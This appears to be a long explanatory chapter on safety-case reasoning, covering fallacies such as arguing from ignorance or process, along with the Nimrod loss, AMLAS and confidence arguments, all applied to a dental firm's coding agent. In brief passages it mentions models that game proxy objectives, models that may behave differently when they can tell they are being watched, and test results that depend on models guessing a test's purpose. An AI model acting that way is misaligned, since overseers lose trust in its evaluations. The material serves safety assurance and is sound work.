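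Some tests can't detect the fault they are meant to detect. Chapar's developers included a small photo-sharing program to check that users see events in the right order. If a user can see a post announcing a new photo, the photo should be there too. But the test confirmed that the post contained the word "Uploaded" and then checked that the same post wasn't empty. It would have passed whether or not the photo was there. Fonseca and colleagues corrected it by changing "post" to "photo".

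AI tests can go wrong in less obvious ways. Çağatan and Zhao's model scored well on interruptibility by misreading the grid, and the results of OpenAI's test of warnings depended on what the models guessed the test was about. A developer who reported the scores without reading the models' reasoning would have missed both problems. Developers can't assume that a benchmark measures what it is named for, though these two cases don't show that AI benchmarks are generally invalid.

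### Nobody found a problem, so there isn't one

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30% chance that the agent's tools contain a serious flaw, and they hire a tester who finds nothing. If the tester finds such flaws 90% of the time, the chance that one remains is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

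If the tester finds them only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. Both testers might submit the same one-line report, so the engineers need to know how good the tester is. They can estimate this by planting flaws, as with the monitor.

Fonseca and colleagues' failure to find protocol bugs is informative partly because their methods found 16 other bugs. They also looked for bugs that others had already found in similar programs. They recommend the same kind of check for verification tools, in which the tool is run on a program that it should reject. This check would immediately catch a tool that approves everything.

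The geologists and engineers behind a Swiss plan proposed burying radioactive waste in a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay. They argued that this would meet the safety requirements for at least ten million years, partly because nobody had identified an issue that could compromise safety. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined this case. One of the two reviewers who assessed the argument initially marked a passage as arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. After discussion, both agreed that the reasoning was sound.

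Under their definition, an argument from ignorance is legitimate if its author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence that found none. They did find gaps elsewhere in the Swiss case. Experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the case didn't list the ones they had rejected or give their reasons, so a reader couldn't judge how wide the search had been.

The burden of proof often shifts without anyone deciding to shift it. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors to watch for this. In its experience, when companies use expert judgement to fill a gap in the evidence, the judgement usually favours the safety case and requires no further work or spending. ONR points out that honest judgement should sometimes go against the safety case. Its inspectors must assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe.

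### Followed the process, so safe

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fire began in a part of the aircraft that crews could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

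BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. In his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

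Those 30 years were evidence, but only about past conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half that time. The fleet was ageing, and the air force had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone involved. The people who wrote the safety case had started from its conclusion, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

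The approvals also gave false assurance. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. At meetings in 2004, it gave the Nimrod team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained open. The Nimrod team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Anyone who concluded that the aircraft must be safe because three organisations had been through the safety case was relying on the unstated premise that they had checked it.

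The Nimrod is an imperfect example of a good process that produced a dangerous product, because the people involved didn't follow the process. The ministry's team broke its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ's approval breached the relevant regulations. A proper audit might have caught these failures. But Haddon-Cave (2017) complained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that audits of military safety cases generally looked at the process and not the substance. Witnesses at an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had said much the same about the railways. A former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

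An auditor who confirms that an aircraft company held a hazard review on the required date learns something about the company, but would have to ask what the review found and whether anyone acted on it to learn about the aircraft. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) points out that arguments that a developer has complied with the process in a standard can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient to support the claim.

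Following a process can still be good evidence if the process has a good track record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods for verifying aircraft software, mainly code reviews, automated code checks and tests, as fairly elementary. The record of these methods in modern aircraft justifies a good deal of trust in them for similar new software, but not in the requirements that the software has to meet. The dental-software firm can't rely on that record for a coding agent, because nobody wrote the agent's behaviour as code that a reviewer could read.

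Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". This wording is better because it focuses the author on particular risks and what controls each one. Authors may still be tempted to claim too much, though. Haddon-Cave repeats Kelly's warning about diagrams in which the author writes in a box that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers readers to a log, where the details are less straightforward.

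### The safeguard is robust, so the hazard is controlled

A safeguard can work perfectly and still leave most of a hazard untouched. Suppose a fraction *c* of the likely leaks from the firm would pass through its network filter, and the filter stops a fraction *s* of those. The share of leaks that still get out is

(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)

If 80% of likely leaks are routed through the filter and it stops 99.9% of those, 20.08% of all likely leaks still get out. A perfect filter would reduce this only to 20%. Further tests of the filter concern only the last 0.08 of a percentage point. To close the gap, the engineers need to study the routes that bypass the filter, such as ticket comments, exported files and any others they haven't listed.

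The same problem arose in European air traffic control. EUROCONTROL considered how to argue that all of its members' airspace was safe, and one proposed argument covered each region separately. Greenwell and colleagues noticed that it left out interactions between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Every region could follow its own rules while two aircraft came too close at a border. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, because the argument infers a property of the whole from its parts without considering how the parts interact. A section on handovers could have supplied the missing premise that these interactions were safe.

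Certification rules can prevent some of these mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that America's Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. It considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards are in the world around the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby add that failures in complex systems often come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or, for AI, the algorithm. The firm's boundary should therefore include the people who read the agent's comments and the engineers who can edit the filter's list.

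A safeguard justifies the conclusion on its own when the hazard has only one route. A locked cabinet controls the risk from the only copy of a document if the cabinet door is the only way to reach it. Software systems rarely have a single route, but designers can sometimes create one. The firm's use of invented patients has a similar effect, because the engineers no longer have to guard every exit from the test database.

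### Passing becomes the requirement

A test usually starts out as evidence that a requirement is met, but a series of reasonable decisions can turn it into the requirement itself. For example, a firm's director requires that its AI agent protect patients' records, and the engineers propose a trial of 3,000 tasks as one source of evidence. A manager then makes a trial without violations the condition for release. The project plan soon lists "zero violations in trial" under requirements, and a new engineer who reads it can't tell that the trial was meant as evidence that the agent protects records.

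The change matters because people now work to pass the test. Suppose the first version of the agent fails, so the engineers adjust it and try again with 3,000 fresh tasks. Suppose also that the adjustments achieve nothing, and every version breaks the rule on one task in 1,000. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean trial. If the engineers are willing to try ten versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

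1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The engineers would then truthfully report a clean trial of 3,000 tasks, but a reader who didn't know about the nine other attempts would place far too much confidence in it. Reusing the same tasks across attempts would be worse, because the engineers could fix the few failures they had seen without changing the rest of the agent's behaviour.

The engineers can restore the evidence by keeping a second set of tasks that nobody uses for adjustments and running it once, on the version they have chosen. If that version fails and they go back to adjusting it, they need a third set, because the second has now influenced their adjustments. They should also report every attempt.

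ONR finds a similar confusion in nuclear safety cases. British law requires companies to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR also publishes numerical targets for risk, and some companies argue that a design is ALARP because it meets them. But a plant could meet every target and still lack a cheap valve that would halve the remaining risk. ONR says a company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not it has met the targets. The targets are useful evidence of how large a risk is, but not of whether anyone could easily reduce it further.

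Some requirements are themselves measurable thresholds. If a customer's contract requires an answer within two seconds, a well-designed timing test can come very close to measuring the requirement itself. Treating a passed test as proof that a requirement is met becomes more dangerous the less closely the test measures what people want.

### Words that change meaning on the way

These substitutions are easiest to miss when the same word appears in the premise and the conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues warn reviewers that a term may change meaning between parts of an argument, which logicians call equivocation. Four words are particularly risky in arguments about AI.

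In traditional engineering, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, **safety** concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the reverse. AI researchers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms, and developers may also call a model safe because it refuses dangerous requests. If a developer shows that a model is safe in this last sense, and a hospital concludes that it is safe to use for calculating doses, the word has changed meaning and the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can still miscalculate a dose.

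A team might call a model "aligned" because it scored well on tests of following the developer's written guidelines. A reader may take the word to mean that the model pursues what people want, without noticing that this claim needs two further arguments. The team would need to show that the guidelines capture what people want, which is a specification argument, and that the model follows them outside the tests, which is a robustness argument.

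Engineers may show that an agent copes with spelling mistakes and missing files, then write in the summary that it is "robust". A manager who is worried about attackers will find this reassuring, even though the engineers have not shown that the agent can withstand an attack.

In machine learning, developers **validate** a model by comparing versions of it on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. In safety engineering, validation means checking that the specification and the system serve the real need. "We validated the model on 10,000 examples" can therefore be true in the machine learning sense even if nobody has asked what the customers need.

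People can disagree about what a term means even when it has a mathematical definition. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet's specification didn't rule out duplicate requests, IronFleet's developers agreed that it didn't but denied that this was a bug. They had promised "linearizability", a strict guarantee that several servers will behave like one, which they understood not to include carrying out each request exactly once. The researchers thought that most programmers relying on the guarantee would expect it to include that. The developers added a code comment explaining what the specification left out, which is the right fix whichever definition is better.

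A reviewer can test for a hidden change of meaning by replacing the suspicious word with the measured result. For example, "The agent is robust, so we can expose it to hostile customers" sounds reasonable. If the measured result is that the agent handled 400 tickets with spelling mistakes, the argument becomes "The agent handled 400 tickets with spelling mistakes, so we can expose it to hostile customers", and the conclusion no longer seems to follow.

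### How often real safety cases do this

Greenwell and colleagues suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. To check, they found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. These were the Swiss waste case and two from EUROCONTROL, one for the plan for the whole airspace and one for a proposal to let aircraft fly closer together vertically. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

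| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Agreed faults | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The most common fault in the vertical-separation case was evidence that had nothing to do with the claim it was supposed to support. For example, one claim was that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified. Those three would be just as true of a useless training course, but a reader who skims the diagram sees four supports for the claim.

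The total of 45 faults overstates the problem somewhat. In the vertical-separation case, 15 of the 29 faults repeated a single inference, so it contained about 15 different mistakes. Both EUROCONTROL cases were preliminary, and the reviewers read only their diagrams, which may have left out support given in the text. The reviewers also expected to find faults, and three selected cases can't provide a rate for the industry. The study is still good evidence that specialists can publish a safety case with obvious gaps in its reasoning.

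It also suggests that reviewers are inconsistent. Only eight of the 45 faults were on both reviewers' lists, partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times, while reviewer B marked every instance. But each also marked two passages in the vertical-separation case as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages. A safety case that has satisfied one careful reader may therefore still contain a word whose meaning changes.

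To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues reduced five general lists of fallacies to 33 that they thought relevant to safety, and sorted them into eight groups by the type of argument in which they appear. An engineer reading a statistical argument can go straight to the mathematical fallacies, such as an unrepresentative sample. Greenwell and colleagues left out deliberate deception and wishful thinking, assuming that safety arguments rarely contain either. The Nimrod inquiry gives reason to doubt this. BAE Systems deliberately withheld the number of open hazards, and the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway comes close to wishful thinking, though a diagram of the argument would not have shown it.

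Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether such a list improves reviews, but their paper came before any results. Students and professional engineers would look for faulty arguments with or without the list. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed using software to find fallacies, because manual reviews take a lot of work and expensive expertise. Interest has since moved to language models, and *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites several projects that explore whether these models can review safety cases or suggest reasons to doubt them. The paper itself proposes a standard form for recording those doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tried the form on two examples and left studies with users for later.

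A convincing trial would plant known substitutions in realistic safety cases and count how many each reviewer caught and how many sound arguments they wrongly rejected. The second count is essential because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every fault. Until a developer has figures like these for a language model, a clean report from the model does not establish that a safety case is free of substitutions.

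### When the substitution is legitimate

An author may argue from one claim to another if the safety case states the premise that connects them and gives enough support for it. How much support is enough should depend on how likely the premise is to be false and what would happen if it were. The firm's engineers can state without much evidence that a ticket from a dental practice will probably be about appointments. They need much better evidence that no approved host passes the agent's text to outsiders, since they have already seen how that assumption could fail.

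A premise can be written down and still never be checked. ONR describes safety cases that contain an unsupported assumption early on, for example that two safety systems are far enough apart for one to survive a fire that destroys the other. Later chapters present the assumption as fact, though nobody has investigated it. The risk grows when different people write and approve the chapters separately, because the person who relies on the assumption may never see the page that introduced it.

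The firm's engineers replace the sentence about 3,000 tasks in their first draft. They now write that, if tickets over the next six months resemble last year's and the agent behaves as it did in the trial, they have 95% confidence that it will try to contact an unlisted host on no more than 0.1% of tasks. They have to explain separately in the case why contacting only approved hosts would protect patients. The director finds the new sentence less reassuring and asks who will check that the tickets haven't changed. The engineers hadn't assigned anyone, so they add a name and a monthly date. They keep the conditions in the same sentence as the figure so that nobody can copy the figure without them.

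## Structuring a case so that each claim has its own argument

The dental-software firm's engineers have written a careful statement about 3,000 tasks and a separate explanation of why contacting only approved hosts would protect patients. They now need to arrange the whole case so that a reader can find each claim, see what supports it and tell which claims to re-examine when something changes. Researchers at the University of York have published several methods for doing this, first for ordinary software and later for machine learning.

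### The 4+1 principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies five principles common to software safety standards in aviation, rail, cars and other industries. Four are about the software and the fifth is about confidence. The paper calls the set "4+1" because the fifth principle applies to the other four.

Under Principle 1, engineers must define safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to a hazard. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, can suffer from "key bounce", in which the software reads one key press as several. If a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour and the software reads the zero twice, the pump delivers 100. A general requirement that the software be correct would not lead anyone to this fault, so Hawkins, Habli and Kelly want requirements that name specific failures.

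Principle 2 is that detailed requirements must keep the intent of the broader ones they came from. In the Warsaw landing, for example, the detailed conditions for unlocking the braking devices did not do so. Engineers can't avoid this problem by writing every detail into the first requirement, because some details depend on later design decisions.

Both principles belong to the specification claim. An engineer who follows them has reason to believe that software meeting its detailed requirements would control the hazards.

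Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Adding the conditions under which it must do so turns this into a robustness claim. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The testers had not checked thoroughly enough how the software would respond to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4+1 is that confidence in the other principles should be in proportion to how much the software contributes to risk. If the main flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the pilots may lose control and have no backup, so its engineers needed the strongest evidence they could get, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor. Because the two fail in sufficiently independent ways, the engineers could accept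 less evidence about the software. A reviewer has to compare the confidence a developer needs under this principle with the confidence that the evidence justifies, as given in the assurance claim.

Principle 4 is harder to place. It requires engineers to identify and deal with hazardous behaviour that arises from side effects of the software's design or mistakes in building it. In 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. When a backup accelerometer failed, the software started using the first one again because a restart had cleared its record of the fault.

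If the specification prohibited any use of a failed accelerometer, the software violated it and the robustness claim was false. The specification claim was false if the specification omitted what the software should remember after a restart, even though the software may have met the specification as written. Principle 4 requires engineers to search for such behaviour, but which claim each discovery affects depends on what they had specified. They may need a new rule, better evidence that the software follows an existing one, or both. An assurance claim covers how thorough the search was.

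According to Hawkins and colleagues, existing standards discuss this kind of search less than anything else in the principles, because the standards treat hazard analysis as a job for the designers of the whole system. This gap is serious for a language model because its developers did not design most of its behaviour and have to discover it afterwards.

In *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013), the same three researchers turned the principles into a reusable argument. Whoever writes the safety case starts with a separate claim for each way the software could contribute to a hazard. For example, a cockpit display may show the wrong altitude because the software passed on wrong values or because it passed on none. The writer then works down through the levels of the design, arguing at each one that the requirements keep the intent of the level above and that the design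 has introduced no new hazard. The writer can also add evidence at each level that the software satisfies the requirements. This approach suits software that people design in layers. A language model's developers have no such layers between the training objective and the model's behaviour, so they have to justify the whole step from one to the other at once, whereas an aircraft engineer could justify the design one layer at a time.

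### AMLAS and learned components

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's 2021 method for assuring components that learn from data. It starts once engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided what the component must contribute to safety. Each of its six stages produces part of an argument.

Suppose the firm wants the agent to reply to customers directly. It could train a small classifier to read each comment that the agent drafts and hold back any that contains a patient's details. The engineers would go through the stages like this:

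1. **Scoping.** They describe the classifier's job and setting, and state which of the system's safety requirements it has to meet. Suppose the requirement is that no more than one comment in 10,000 reaches a customer with another practice's patient in it.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into requirements that they can test on the model, and argue that the translation is right. If the agent puts such details into one draft in 200, the classifier may miss at most 2% of them, because 1/200 × 2% = 1/10,000. It must also cope with misspelt names and with details pasted in as a table.
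3. **Data.** They argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough, and keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final check.
4. **Learning.** They justify the type of model and the training method, and show that the model meets its requirements in the developers' own tests.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers check the model against the same requirements, with data that the developers have not used.
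6. **Deployment.** They argue that the system still meets its safety requirements with the classifier installed, even when the classifier makes mistakes or conditions differ from those they assumed.

The data stage has to support one claim about the training data, which affect what the classifier does, and another about the verification data, which affect what anyone can conclude about it. A random set of 10,000 drafts would contain about 50 with patients' details. Even if the classifier caught all 50, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.8%. To lower the bound to 2%, the engineers would need about 150 such drafts without a miss. They could get these by collecting about 30,000 random drafts or by searching specifically for drafts with patients' details.

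The deployment stage revisits the specification. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of the dangerous drafts and wrongly holds back 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, it would hold back about 49 dangerous ones and 199 harmless ones. Four in five of the held drafts would be false alarms, so the staff who review them might start to release them without reading them. Patients' details would then get out even though the classifier still met its requirements.

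AMLAS suits this classifier much better than it suits the coding agent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for models trained for a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. The firm bought the agent's language model from a supplier, so it didn't choose the training data or method and can't argue that either was suitable.

### A separate argument for confidence

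Suppose the engineers claim that the filter blocks unlisted hosts and support the claim with four statements: the filter passed its tests, the testers were qualified, the test software was up to date, and an outside company reviewed the test plan. Only the first statement is about the filter, and the other three are reasons to trust the test result.

Safety cases often mix claims about the system with reasons to believe those claims. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, think this happens because authors include anything that might have some bearing on safety. The argument grows long and rambling, and nobody notices when a necessary step is missing. Hawkins and colleagues propose splitting it into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system that have a direct role in controlling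 a hazard. The confidence argument explains why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument.

The author joins the two at "assurance claim points", which appear in a GSN diagram as small black rectangles on the links. There are three kinds of link to mark:

- from smaller claims to a larger one, where the author has to justify the inference, for example that a pump is safe if each of its hazards is under control;
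- from a claim to its context, where the author has to show that something like a list of hazards is right for this system and setting;
- from a claim to its evidence, where the author has to show that a test was suitable and that people carried it out properly.

For each link, the author gives reasons for believing it, identifies gaps in what is known about it, and argues that the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if it did. The paper's example is an imaginary insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. A word processor might have corrupted the document, but nobody has reported such a fault, and tests of the finished pump would reveal a design that didn't match its description.

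The same pump's safety argument divides insulin doses into those that the patient commanded and those that the patient did not. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send one. If the definition of a commanded dose doesn't make clear whether the attacker's dose counts, both halves of the argument may leave it out, even though together they seem to cover every dose. An author who has to defend the definition at a marked point in the argument is more likely to notice this gap.

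In this scheme, specification and robustness claims belong in the safety argument, and assurance claims belong in the confidence argument.

Two linked arguments are harder to maintain and review than one. When the supplier releases a new model, an engineer may replace the trial results in the safety argument and forget to update the confidence argument, which still describes how the firm sampled tasks for the old trial. A reviewer also has to move back and forth between the two. Hawkins and colleagues concede that writing a confidence argument for every link may be impractical in a large case, and suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They also warn that several lines of argument can share one weakness, which someone who checks each link separately could miss. For example, the firm's trial and its monitor's log both depend on the agent behaving normally, even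 though it may be able to tell that someone is watching.

A single argument has the same links. Its author still assumes that the tasks were a fair sample, but has no obvious place to say why. Marked points also help the engineers see what to reopen. When the model is replaced, they reopen the points attached to evidence about the agent's behaviour and can leave those about the ticket system as they are. To help with moving back and forth, *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* proposes displaying the confidence argument in the context of the main one. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate confidence argument in the cases it receives.

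This reply is persuasive for a case of moderate size, but little evidence supports it. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core from their own preliminary experience, without a controlled comparison.

The separation may also tempt an author to move a weak but essential premise into the confidence argument, where it looks like a detail about the quality of the evidence. To check for this, the engineers can cross out a statement and suppose that everything else in the safety argument is true. If the conclusion could then be false, the statement is a premise and has to go back into the safety argument. For example, "the ticket system doesn't e-mail the agent's comments" is a premise, because without it records could leave even if the agent obeyed its rule. Crossing out "we drew the tasks at random" wouldn't make the agent any less safe, so that statement belongs in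 the confidence argument. By this test, the claim that a hazard list is complete is also a premise, although the insulin pump example deals with it at a confidence point.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a framework whose three parts resemble Zave and Jackson's formula. The safety specification describes acceptable effects on the world, so in Zave and Jackson's terms it is a requirement, *R*. The world model serves as domain knowledge, *K*, and the verifier checks the system against both. The paper grades the options for each part, from nothing to an ideal that may be unattainable, and each part still needs some human argument.

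The safety specification needs an argument that its mathematical description covers the harm people care about. This is fairly easy to argue for a DNA synthesiser that must refuse to make certain pathogens, provided someone can defend the list of pathogens. It is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system might exploit the difference between the stand-in and the harm itself, as the models trained on Boat Race did. They could also learn the specification from data about people's preferences, but several specifications may fit the data equally well, however much they collect.

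The verifier can use anything from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to check. People don't have to understand a long proof if they can trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long. They still have to argue that this program works and that the proof applies to the system in use. They also need to consider the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

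The world model has to predict what will happen if the AI system produces a given output. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a weak world model. A model of cause and effect that experts have fully audited is stronger, and a model derived from the laws of physics is stronger still.

Critics can object that even if the proof is flawless, the difficult part of the safety case is now the world model. For example, to prove that a chatbot's medical advice will not hurt anyone, the developer needs a model of the patients' bodies and of what they will do with the advice.

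Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies. They say that the guarantee can allow for doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This keeps the guarantee from overstating safety, but it can also make the guarantee weak. Suppose the coding agent takes a million steps a week, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each. The proof then guarantees only a 37% chance of safety for the week. The true chance may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

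They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of the plan it has chosen, while a safety proof needs predictions for every plan it might choose. The system's own model may also be unreadable to people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest describing a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. That would work for the firm's network filter, which drops a connection to an unlisted host whatever a receptionist writes, but not for a rule that is safe only if nobody switches the ticket system's e-mails back on.

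Their best reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The firm's argument from 3,000 tasks assumes that next month's tickets will resemble last year's, and that assumption is itself a small world model. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine the world model closely, but not to prefer testing to proof.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

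Habli and colleagues were concerned that safety cases for AI had split into two kinds. Cases for frontier models mostly ask whether a model is dangerous to society, apart from any particular use. Older work deals with a system that has a definite job, such as driving a car. Their BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", connects four smaller arguments:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness;
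- a system argument about the hazards and safeguards of everything around the model, including the people;
- an argument for each model trained for a specific purpose, based on AMLAS;
- an argument for each general-purpose model, based on capability tests, independent audits and simulated attacks.

This division is useful for the dental-software firm. The supplier of the language model may have good evidence that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, but that evidence has no bearing on whether the ticket system e-mails a patient's name, so the firm has to write the system argument itself. It also has to justify the trade-off in using invented patients, which protects privacy but leaves some faults undiscovered and means a few practices will wait longer for repairs.

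The BIG argument divides a case by layer, but each layer still needs its own specification, robustness and assurance claims. In one example from Habli and colleagues, a system recommends treatment for sepsis. It should not unnecessarily recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, so its developers penalise such recommendations in training. Doctors can judge whether the penalty describes the right danger, but only tests of the trained system can show whether it worked.

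*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case by type of reasoning. Earlier templates, such as AISI's for cyberattacks, each dealt with a particular risk. Lee and colleagues want parts that developers can reuse for many risks, so they sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. They observe that different teams may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim". Their types overlap by design, so they can help an author find a suitable form of argument, but a reader still has to work out whether a claim is about specification, robustness or assurance.

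Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems are often judged against people or older systems that nobody ever certified, so the developer makes a comparative argument that the new system is no worse. Suppose the firm showed that its agent leaks records no more often than its engineers did. That would be reassuring only if the engineers' leak rate had been acceptable, which the comparison can't establish. Lee and colleagues also warn that suppliers may update a model without giving the customer any control over the change. The firm's case covers the agent "with its current model", so the firm needs advance notice of updates or a way to refuse them.

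*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that software should assemble much of the case. Each piece of evidence becomes a record containing a property, a description, a metric, a value, the test conditions and a link to the results. It also includes a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the tested file that changes if the file changes. An engineer therefore can't accidentally use a test of the old model to support a claim about the new one, which would remove one difficulty of maintaining two linked arguments.

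Rules then combine the records. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80. The software calculates a new score:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

That is the right average over documents, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the average weighted by questions is only 0.875. Another rule combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 by taking the lower score. Whether this is conservative, as Zhao calls it, depends on how the models vote. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the combined score could be as low as 0.4.

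The rules can also contain an unstated specification claim. Zhao's example treats the chatbot as "truthful" if its documents are accurate and it usually retrieves the right ones, so a chatbot that found the right document and then misreported it could pass. The chatbot's error rate later rises from 2% to 5%, and the software restores the previous version. Zhao suggests that the errors increased because users had begun asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, in which case the previous version might do no better. Zhao offers the chatbot as an illustration and recommends signed human reviews for properties that software can't measure. This kind of automation is good at keeping evidence attached to the right version of a system, but someone still has to argue that each rule for combining evidence is valid.

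Richard Hawkins, who worked on most of York's methods, doubts that notations and tools are the main problem. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he argues that a better process would improve safety cases most. He wants authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe, because otherwise they tend to notice only what supports the conclusion they hope for.

### The coding agent's argument

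The firm's engineers take this advice before they draw anything. They decide against the classifier, which would need a long argument of its own, and instead restrict the agent to internal comments customers never see. Then they spend an afternoon trying to get a patient's name out of the firm without breaking the agent's rules.

They find that patients' details can get out through the code store, which is on the approved list. A receptionist names a patient in a ticket, and the agent copies the name into an automated test as an example. An engineer approves the change, and the name goes out in the part of the next release that every practice installs on its own computers. The engineers change the release process to remove tests and code comments, and ask whoever approves a change to look for patients' details in the rest.

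Their argument now looks like this:

- **Top claim.** On tickets that staff assign over the next six months, the agent keeps the risk of customer records leaving the firm acceptably low.
  - **Specification claim.** If the agent contacts only approved hosts and posts only internal comments, that risk is acceptably low.
    - S1. The test database contains only invented patients.
    - S2. The ticket system never e-mails internal comments.
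    - S3. The release process removes tests and code comments, and an engineer checks the rest for patients' details.
    - S4. The agent's text has no other route out of the firm.
  - **Robustness claim.** With its filter and restricted account, the agent obeys both rules on every ticket, including hostile ones.
    - R1. The filter drops every connection to an unlisted host.
    - R2. The agent's account can't post comments that customers see.
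    - R3. The agent can't change or get round the filter or the account's settings.
    - R4. With the filter off, the agent tried to contact no unlisted host in 3,000 tasks.
  - **Assurance claims.** The evidence justifies the confidence that the engineers state in the two claims above.
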